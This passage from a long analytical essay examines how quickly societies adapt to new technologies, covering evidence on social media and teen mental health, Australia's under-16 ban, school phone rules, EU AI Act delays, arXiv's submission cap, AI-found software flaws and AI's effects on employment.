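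Haidt and his colleagues reply that such averages combine television with Instagram and boys with girls. For girls and social media, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, which would account for 2% to 4% of the variation. Their more basic objection is that these studies compare heavy users with light users, but a girl who stays off Instagram still has friends who are on it. If social media has harmed her friendships anyway, comparing her with heavy users will miss that harm.

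In the largest experiments, researchers paid adults to stop using social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 people before the 2020 US election. Some left a platform for six weeks and others for only one. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram benefit seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

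Facebook's early history gives some evidence about whole groups, because the site opened to one American college after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared students' answers to health surveys before and after Facebook reached their college, and found that mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. This estimate includes the effect of friends joining, which addresses Haidt's objection, but it concerns college students and a much simpler version of the site.

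Evidence from experiments on children is more limited. In a Danish trial that Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues published in 2024, some of the 89 families gave up their smartphones and cut leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. Their children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation compared with those of children in the other families. That is a large effect, but the trial was small, the families knew which group they were in, and the limits covered all leisure screen use, not just social media. Many of the children were also too young for social media.

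The experiments suggest that social media slightly harms young adults on average, and perhaps affects young women the most. They don't settle whether it caused most of the rise in teenage depression, because taking six weeks off Instagram is different from growing up when nobody had it.

If Haidt is right about the harm, a teenager may be unable to avoid it alone. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Many of these students seem to have had the judgement to see a problem but lacked a shared norm that would let them act on it. Age limits and school phone bans are partly attempts to create such a norm.

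### Did the fastest adopters adapt?

Young people have at least started to respond to social media. In Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (2025), 48% of American teenagers said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32% two years earlier, and 44% said they had cut back. These answers are better evidence of adaptation than the number of accounts, but they are self-reported, and cutting back doesn't prove that anyone became happier or slept longer.

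In fraud reports to the US Federal Trade Commission, people in their twenties have been more likely than people in their seventies to say they lost money, though the older group typically lost larger sums. This gives little support to the idea that growing up online teaches people to avoid being cheated there. The evidence is weak, however, because the reports cover every kind of fraud, not just online fraud, and leave out people who didn't report it.

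Convincing evidence of adaptation would show that the same amount of use does less damage over time. Researchers could test this by repeating the same deactivation experiment every few years with people of the same age. If users were adapting, those who quit should gain less each time. An experiment by Allcott and colleagues found a gain of 0.09 SD from leaving Facebook in 2018, and a later experiment found a gain of 0.06 SD in 2020. But the comparison group in the later experiment also left for a week, so the difference doesn't establish a trend. Even a real decline could come from the company changing its product rather than users learning to handle it.

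A researcher could give people of different ages the same chatbot answers, some with planted errors, and record who checks the answers and who catches the errors. Repeating the test every two years with both the original 20-year-olds and a new group of 20-year-olds would help show whether people improve with practice or later cohorts start out better.

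## How quickly laws, schools and scientific institutions respond

An institution that seems slow to deal with a technology may be waiting for any of several things. Researchers may need years to show that a widely used product does harm. Lawmakers or head teachers may then take years to make a rule about it, and companies and users may take years to obey the rule. These delays have different remedies, since better research does nothing for a rule that nobody enforces. Dates can separate them:

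- The **evidence interval** runs from wide use of a technology to credible evidence that it does harm.
- The **rule interval** runs from that evidence to the adoption of a rule.
- The **compliance interval** runs from adoption until most people and companies under the rule follow it.

Each date involves some judgement. Wide use could mean use by half of a population or by a tenth, and researchers disagree about when evidence becomes credible. The intervals also needn't follow one another. If a legislature acts on a hunch before there is evidence, the rule interval is negative.

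### Social media from 2004 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2004 | Facebook opens to Harvard students |
| September 2006 | Facebook opens to anyone aged 13 or over |
| 2011 | Half of American adults use social media |
| 2020 | Allcott and colleagues publish an experiment in which leaving Facebook slightly improved well-being |
| September 2021 | The Wall Street Journal reports on leaked Facebook research about Instagram and teenage girls |
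| 2022 | Braghieri and colleagues link Facebook's arrival at colleges to worse mental health |
| October 2023 | Britain passes its Online Safety Act, whose main child-safety duties apply from July 2025 |
| November 2024 | Australia's Parliament passes a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts |
| 10 December 2025 | The Australian minimum age takes effect |
| November 2026 | Australia's High Court hears two challenges to it |

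If wide use began in 2011 and the 2020 experiment counts as credible evidence, the evidence took nine years to arrive and Australia took four more to make its rule. If only the 2022 study is convincing, those intervals are eleven years and two. Odgers, who thinks the research still doesn't show large effects, could say that Australia made its rule before it had the evidence.

Parliamentary procedure took up very little of this time. The Australian bill passed both houses in about a week, so the legislature was fast enough once the government had decided to act. In the United States, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Slower growth in social media would not have settled the disagreement over the bill, which technology companies lobbied against and civil liberties groups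 opposed because they feared censorship.

A 1998 American privacy law, which predates the major social media platforms, restricts what websites can collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Facebook and most later platforms responded by requiring users to be at least 13, but they mostly took users' word for their age. The gap between the law and compliance has lasted more than two decades.

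Other countries have passed or proposed measures like Australia's. France passed a law in 2023 that required parental consent for users under 15, but it never took effect because it conflicted with EU law. The National Assembly voted for an outright minimum age of 15 in January 2026. The main Danish parties had agreed on the same age in November 2025.

### Australia's first year

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so that sounds like nearly complete compliance.

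Surveys of the children suggest a smaller change. eSafety reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% just before the law took effect to 42.1% three months later. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) puts the follow-up sample at 803 children aged 10 to 15, which is large enough to show that account holding really fell. But only about one account holder in five had gone. Many of the 4.7 million accounts were probably duplicates or abandoned, or belonged to children who opened new ones.

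A widely repeated figure makes compliance look even worse. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) cites government research that found seven in ten underage children kept accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. If 42.1% of under-16s had an account on any platform, that figure can't describe all under-16s, so it probably describes those who already had accounts.

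Children could easily get round Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes testers who opened 50 accounts and gave their age as 16. Nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. The regulator found that platforms also let children repeat the same age check until they passed, according to JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026).

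Enforcement has been slower than the regulator planned. In March, eSafety (2026) announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on any enforcement by mid-year. In late October, it was still preparing a court case, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The law's design explains much of this. It requires platforms only to take "reasonable steps" to keep children out. To win a penalty, eSafety has to work out which steps each company could have taken, how well they would have worked and what they would have cost. A rule that platforms must check identity documents would be much easier to enforce, but every adult would have to hand over documents too.

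Company resistance explains some of the rest. Reddit is one of the challengers in the High Court. Meta says it has removed more than 750,000 underage accounts and wants phone systems or app stores to check ages instead, as Stanciuc reports. A single check might work better than ten separate ones, but it would shift most of the job to Apple and Google. The speed of technological change seems to have mattered little, since all five services are more than eight years old and asking users for proof of age required no new technology.

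### Phones at school

Schools have been faster than legislatures to restrict phones, and also faster to lift those restrictions. According to US government surveys, 91% of American public schools prohibited non-academic phone use in the 2009–10 school year, 66% in 2015–16 and 77% in 2019–20. Many schools had the rule before most teenagers owned a smartphone and dropped it as more of them got one. These schools had decided that the rule was no longer worth the trouble, perhaps because parents wanted to reach their children.

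National and state governments restricted phones in schools later. France banned them for pupils up to about 15 in 2018, and Florida passed the first statewide restriction in the US in 2023. UNESCO counted bans in 60 education systems at the end of 2023 and 79 a year later.

Pupils can start complying with a phone ban within a few days, because teachers can see a phone and take it away. A ban has less effect on what pupils do after school. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools and found that pupils under strict rules used their phones less during the school day, but not clearly less over the whole week.

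### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act early, in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. It mainly targeted "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses borrowers. There was already some evidence that such systems could do harm. In 2018, for example, Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down women's CVs.

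The dates changed in 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses apply, such as some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office gains its full enforcement role |
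| 2 December 2026 | New bans apply to AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms the two high-risk deadlines, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by 29 July, a few days before the original deadline. The rules on stand-alone systems will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. About half of that time falls after the Act became law.

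According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the official reason for the postponement was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to show compliance. The delay resulted mostly from the Act's design. The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves standards bodies to work out the details. When those bodies ran late, the timetable had to move. Rapid change in AI may have made the standards harder to write, but some of the systems they cover, such as software that ranks job applicants, were not new.

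Businesses also wanted the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Arba Kokalari, who helped steer the amendments through the European Parliament, defended them as a way to keep technology companies in Europe, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. It's hard to say how much this pressure mattered, because the standards were late regardless. A government that strongly preferred the original date could perhaps have issued temporary guidance instead.

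The stand-alone rules have been postponed by 16 months. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow about twentyfold in that time. But a duty to keep records and let a human overrule the system applies equally well to a much better model. The delay most harms people whom a biased system rejects before the rules take effect.

The new bans came much faster. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an international scandal by making sexualised images of real women and children. The EU adopted its ban on 29 June, a rule interval of about six months, and companies had five more months to prepare before it applied on 2 December. The harm was obvious without a long study, few politicians wanted to defend the apps, and legislators were already considering an AI bill. It is too early to measure compliance.

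### American and Chinese rules

The United States has also moved fairly quickly on narrow harms. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A year later California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it took effect in January 2026. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a complaint.

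Broader American rules have met with deliberate opposition, which it would be odd to describe as a failure to keep up. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

China's rules on public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. In September 2025, China began to require labels on AI-generated content. Chinese agencies can issue such rules without waiting for a legislature, and companies have strong reasons to obey them. But a rule that arrives quickly isn't necessarily a good one. The 2023 rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which many people outside China would consider harmful in itself.

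### Schools and chatbots

New York City's school system responded to ChatGPT faster than most legislatures could have. It blocked the chatbot on its networks in January 2023, about five weeks after release, and reversed the decision in May.

Most schools took longer. UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in 2023 and found that fewer than one in ten had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. By spring 2025, 45% of American principals told the research organisation RAND that their school or district had policies or guidance on AI. In the same round of surveys, 34% of teachers knew of a policy on AI and academic integrity. More than 80% of students said teachers hadn't explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork, although 54% used it for this. More schools probably have policies now.

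RAND found that the share of American school districts that had trained teachers on AI roughly doubled in a year, from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% in autumn 2024. But the 2024 figure was 67% in low-poverty districts and only 39% in high-poverty ones. Both kinds of district faced the same chatbots, so the speed of AI can't explain the gap, which probably reflects differences in money and staff time.

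Schools also lack good evidence about which rules work. The trials of AI tutors have had conflicting results, and a head who waited for consistent results would leave teachers without guidance for years. A cautious school might instead adopt a rule for one term, compare pupils' supervised work before and after, and expect to revise the rule.

### Orben and Matias on slow research

Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who leads Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued in *Science* in April 2025 that research on digital harms is too slow for governments and the public to hold technology companies to account. Orben had already described psychology's trouble keeping up in her account of the cycle of panics, but here she and Matias put more of the blame on the companies.

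The University of Cambridge summarises Orben and Matias's account as a cycle in which companies release products first and look for problems afterwards. Companies spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to university scientists and charities with far less money and little access to company data. Good evidence that a product causes harm, rather than merely accompanying it, then arrives late or never. Without that evidence, governments find it hard to regulate, and companies have less reason to pay for research. Orben and Matias compare this with the oil and chemical industries, which also used the slow pace of science to put off responsibility.

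Products can change every week and adapt to each user, so a study may be out of date before researchers finish it.

Research on Facebook suggests that access to the platform matters more than how fast it changes. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what almost 700,000 users saw in their feeds to test whether other people's emotions affected their own. Outside researchers couldn't have run that experiment. Even when they have worked with the company, publication has been slow. Allcott and colleagues ran their largest experiment in 2020, and its results on users' emotional state came out in 2025. Neither the lack of access nor the delay in publication had much to do with how often the app changed.

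Orben and Matias propose several remedies:

- **Registries of harm.** People would report incidents, much as they report polluted rivers, and officials would add information about technology to existing records such as those on deaths.
- **Minimum viable evidence.** Panels of experts, affected communities or members of the public would set a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. Researchers could then test remedies while they were still studying the harm.
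- **A penalty for obstruction.** The standard would drop further if a company blocked independent research or hid its own safety tests.
- **Public rankings.** An independent body would rank products by their potential for harm, as one already does for chemicals, to encourage safer designs.

The proposed penalty for obstruction is probably the cleverest of these because withholding data, which now helps a company, would instead make intervention easier. The EU has tried a more direct approach. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms.

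People report more to registries when news coverage has described what to look for, so registries are better at suggesting what to study than at showing how common a harm is. The lower standard of proof could also lead a panel to approve remedies for harms that turn out not to exist. Such a mistake would do little damage if the remedy is a trial in 20 schools, but much more if it is a national law.

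Australia has done something close to what Orben and Matias recommend. It introduced its minimum age law before researchers agreed, and eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years to study the effects, with first results published from month three. But the law applied to every Australian child on the same day, so researchers have no similar group without it for comparison. If teenagers' sleep improves by 2027, researchers will struggle to tell whether the law was the reason.

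### Too many papers for arXiv's moderators

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check each submission for basic quality. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took nearly eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

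AI makes it easier both to do research and to write papers that aren't worth reading, and a count of submissions doesn't distinguish between the two. Gault (2026) reports that moderators have seen more papers of narrow scope, more studies split into several papers, and more text that is dense and written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submits many of the poor papers. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

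From 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two papers a month to arXiv and have at most three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. But arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

That is a rise of about 4% from September, compared with growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the cap, but there's no sign yet that it reduced the total. One reason might be a loophole that telescoper (2026) noticed the day after the announcement. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors, so a large group can take turns submitting. The total is also a poor measure of the cap's success. If the cap mainly limits people who flood the site, a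 better measure is how long an ordinary paper waits.

arXiv was not slow to make rules. Within a year it had stopped accepting most unreviewed survey and opinion papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, introduced one-year bans for careless AI-written work, and capped submissions. Its difficulty was that each paper still needed a volunteer's attention. Here the speed of AI really does seem to be the main cause, because the number of papers doubled and the number of willing experts presumably didn't.

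The cap was still arXiv's choice. Avasthi (2026) objects that it limits how much science enters the record to what volunteers have time to read, even if researchers with AI tools can now produce good results in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The objection is fair for unusually productive scientists, who have to wait because of what others submit, but without some limit their papers would wait in the queue anyway. Paying moderators, or using AI to sort submissions before people see them, would address the shortage of moderators' time more directly.

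### Flaws found faster than programmers fix them

Much of the world's software relies on open-source code, which anyone can use. Small groups of maintainers, often volunteers, look after this code. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. By 2 November the project had found 37,966 possible flaws.

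Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, follows these through Anthropic's public register, using an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public register | 7,349 |
| Of those, duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | 4,866 |
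| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The register gained 4,613 entries and only 15 fixes between early September and early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has criticized Glasswing from the start. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had patched 629 flaws, including some whose entries nobody had updated. That is still only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers.

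People are the bottleneck at two points. Someone has to confirm that a possible flaw is real, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step", and a maintainer then has to repair it without breaking anything. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them all. This moved the checking from a rich company to much poorer projects.

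The findings need checking. Outside firms had examined 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% valid, but the valid ones include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, got a much less useful batch. Of 34 published reports, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine still awaited a verdict. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, which spares its security team some confidential work.

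Other projects have sent fewer reports and checked them first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of AI findings down to 99 private reports for six projects. KIberblick, which runs its own small search, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. Nobody outside KIberblick has confirmed that figure, and its sample may have contained easier flaws. Still, it suggests that the Glasswing backlog comes partly from how the reports reach maintainers, not only from maintainers' inability to keep up.

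AI could also write patches for security flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models from the first half of 2026 to patch six serious flaws. The models seldom blocked every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Newer models may do better, but a maintainer who has received a bad patch still has to check the next one just as carefully.

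So far attackers seem to have made little use of the software flaws that Anthropic found. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 flaws in the public record for 2026. It credited 442 of them to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of those. But attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws, and the count leaves out flaws not yet published.

AI's speed is part of the cause here, because models can search code around the clock and volunteers can't keep up with the repairs. But unlike the flood of papers, most of these flaws existed before any AI looked for them, some for years. A slower search would give maintainers a shorter list, but it would make the software safer only if attackers, who can buy similar tools, also searched more slowly.

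## How quickly workplaces and labour markets adjust

Employers also have to adapt to AI, and many of their staff started using it first. In May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. The share of workplaces using AI is much lower. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that 25.0% of US establishments used AI, according to the Census Bureau. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

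Both figures can be right, because a count of workplaces gives a corner shop the same weight as a hospital. If a town has one firm of 100 people that uses AI and three firms of five people each that don't, only 25% of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 87% of the workers. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, reports that the 18% of US firms that used AI in late 2025 and early 2026 employed 32% of workers.

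Firm size doesn't explain the whole gap. At the time, 41% of workers used AI for their jobs. Even if everyone at the firms that reported using AI was among them, more than a fifth of these users (about 9% of all workers) must have worked somewhere that reported no AI use or that the Census survey leaves out, such as a government office. Some firms may report no use because the manager who fills in the form doesn't know that, for example, the bookkeeper pastes invoices into ChatGPT.

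Estimates of AI use also depend on the survey's wording and sample. In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover AI use "in any business function", so earlier figures aren't comparable. Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025) describes a survey in which Goldman Sachs asked 100 of its investment bankers about their clients. It found 37% of companies using AI when the Census estimate was 10%, presumably because companies that hire Goldman Sachs are much larger than the typical business.

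Surveys of workers also differ in how often someone must use AI to count as a user. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) gives Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026, when 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% used it at least monthly. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports 28% for weekly use, from a two-year study that Gallup helped to run. These figures are consistent with one another, but the St. Louis Fed's 39% for weekly use doesn't fit them, so the choice of sample probably matters too.

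Fewer companies can show a financial result. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, unchanged from before. That is higher than the Census figure for using AI at all, which suggests that McKinsey surveys companies that are larger or keener on AI. Reporting some effect is also easier than quantifying it. According to Fortune (2026), only 1% of S&P 500 management teams had quantified AI's effect on earnings by March.

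### What executives expect

Executives don't expect many more firms to start using AI over the next three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks surveys of firms, including work by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and its latest figures come from senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some in that period. In most of the countries, executives expected use of generative AI to fall and use of machine learning, robots and autonomous vehicles to rise.

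These forecasts are fairly weak evidence that AI has nearly finished spreading. In the Census survey, American firms have recently underestimated their own adoption by 2.3 percentage points when forecasting only six months ahead. The forecasts also don't cover how intensively firms use AI, so a firm with one chatbot subscription could rebuild every department around AI without changing the adoption rate.

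### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation may also explain why AI's effect on national productivity is so hard to find. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) argues that when a technology such as electricity or AI arrives, official statistics understate productivity at first and overstate it later, because they miss most of the effort that firms put into reorganising.

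Take an insurance office with 100 staff (the figures are invented):

| Year | Staff handling claims | Staff reorganising | Claims handled | Claims per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90,000 | 900 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 80,000 | 800 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 120,000 | 1,200 |

In years 2 and 3, the staff who aren't handling claims are producing new procedures, clean records and trained colleagues, which economists call intangible capital. Statisticians would have recorded an investment if the office had bought a machine, but they record nothing when it produces these assets itself. Measured productivity therefore falls by 20%, and the office seems to be getting worse.

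In year 4, measured productivity jumps by 50%, although the office handles only 20% more claims than it did at the start. Statisticians also treat the whole gain as greater efficiency, when part of it is a return on the 30 staff-years the office invested earlier.

In symbols, the error in the official growth rate is roughly:

true growth − measured growth = s₁·g₁ − s₂·g₂

Here g₁ is the growth of intangible investment, g₂ is the growth of the stock of intangible capital, and s₁ and s₂ are their weights in the economy. At first, investment grows quickly and the stock is tiny, so official figures are too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock keeps growing, and the figures are too high.

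Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once they counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred that investment from stock-market values, since investors often pay more for a company than its recorded assets would justify. The method would be risky for AI if investors are currently paying too much.

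The J-curve theory is also hard to refute. Poor productivity today fits the theory, but also fits a technology that doesn't help much. Telling the two explanations apart requires direct evidence that firms are reorganising, or a date by which productivity should have risen.

Suh and Oh's findings from South Korea fit neither story very well. Workers who had used AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but those who saved more time didn't produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure at work. If so, output will rise only when employers notice the spare time or give workers a reason to use it. There are also signs of a dip in output, since 36% of users reported producing less than before, and two fifths of those said they weren't yet used to the tools.

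Rapid improvement in AI could lengthen the dip if an office has to rebuild its procedures for each new model, or shorten it if better models require fewer changes to those procedures.

### The work that AI does

In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues measured which parts of people's jobs involve AI. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for that worker's occupation. Workers picked the tasks they actually did, and AI users then said which of those tasks AI regularly helped with.

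| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work |
|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85.4% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% |
| Software developers | 78.8% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3% |

About 15% of occupations had rates of AI use above 70%, but the highest rate for any single task was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Programmers and executives therefore reach high rates by using AI for several tasks, though many of their colleagues still do each of those tasks without it.

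Economists often estimate a job's "exposure" to AI by rating how much AI could help with its tasks. Clerical jobs, such as receptionist, tend to score high, but actual use in those jobs is low, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Across occupations, the exposure scores that Bick and colleagues tested explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use. Estimates of job losses based on exposure therefore partly reflect what AI could do in workplaces that don't yet use it.

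Their framework also shows why wide adoption can have a small effect. The gain in national productivity is the sum, over all tasks, of

task's share of all work × share of workers using AI for it × productivity gain for those users

If a task makes up 5% of all work, 60% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 20% more productive, the economy gains 0.6%.

The gains are also uneven between people. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all hours saved. Bick and colleagues find that people who use AI for one task tend to take it up for others, so use per person may grow even if the number of users levels off.

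### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to look for early effects of AI on employment. They included only firms with records for every month since January 2021, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked the number of workers of each age in each group from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

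In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for anything that affected a whole firm. Their 2026 version extended the data to June 2026 and used a simpler measure. By then, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and risen by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall on the same measure was 15%.

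Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers reduced the number of these jobs mostly by hiring fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations didn't increase. This kind of adjustment is hard to see because companies don't announce the hires they decide not to make. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but that count would not include people who were never hired.

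Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. In support of this idea, the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use Claude to automate tasks, while young people's employment was flat or rising in jobs where people use it more as a collaborator. But this evidence relies on matching chatbot conversations to occupations, which Bick and colleagues found unreliable. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, a listed task in the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

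Critics have offered other explanations for the whole pattern. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, while others pointed to remote work or overhiring by technology companies. The 2026 revision addresses these explanations quite well, showing that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded.

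Education is a bigger problem. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind employment in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, and adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8, which could be due to chance. Graduate jobs may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may mainly affect graduate jobs, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

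### Near-zero effects in Denmark

Danish records give a very different impression. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Because they knew who used chatbots, they didn't have to rely on exposure scores. They compared changes in pay and hours between users and non-users, and between workplaces that had and hadn't invested in AI.

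The differences were close to zero. The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after adoption, including in early-career jobs. Yet most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives. A University of Chicago summary of the paper says employers had mainly rearranged tasks, giving people new duties such as checking AI output. So Danish workplaces were adapting, with little effect on pay or hours.

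The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Comparing workers who already have jobs can't detect people whom nobody hired, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change for existing workers either. Humlum and Vestergaard's workplace comparison is harder to reconcile with falling recruitment, since fewer recruits should reduce a workplace's total hours. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the American gap has kept growing since the Danish surveys. Firms that don't use AI may also have cut hiring because they expect to use it soon, which a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss.

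### Graduates, older workers and recessions

The newest American evidence is also mixed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined recent graduates' unemployment from June to August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. The rate didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed was nearly two percentage points higher, but it didn't increase significantly either.

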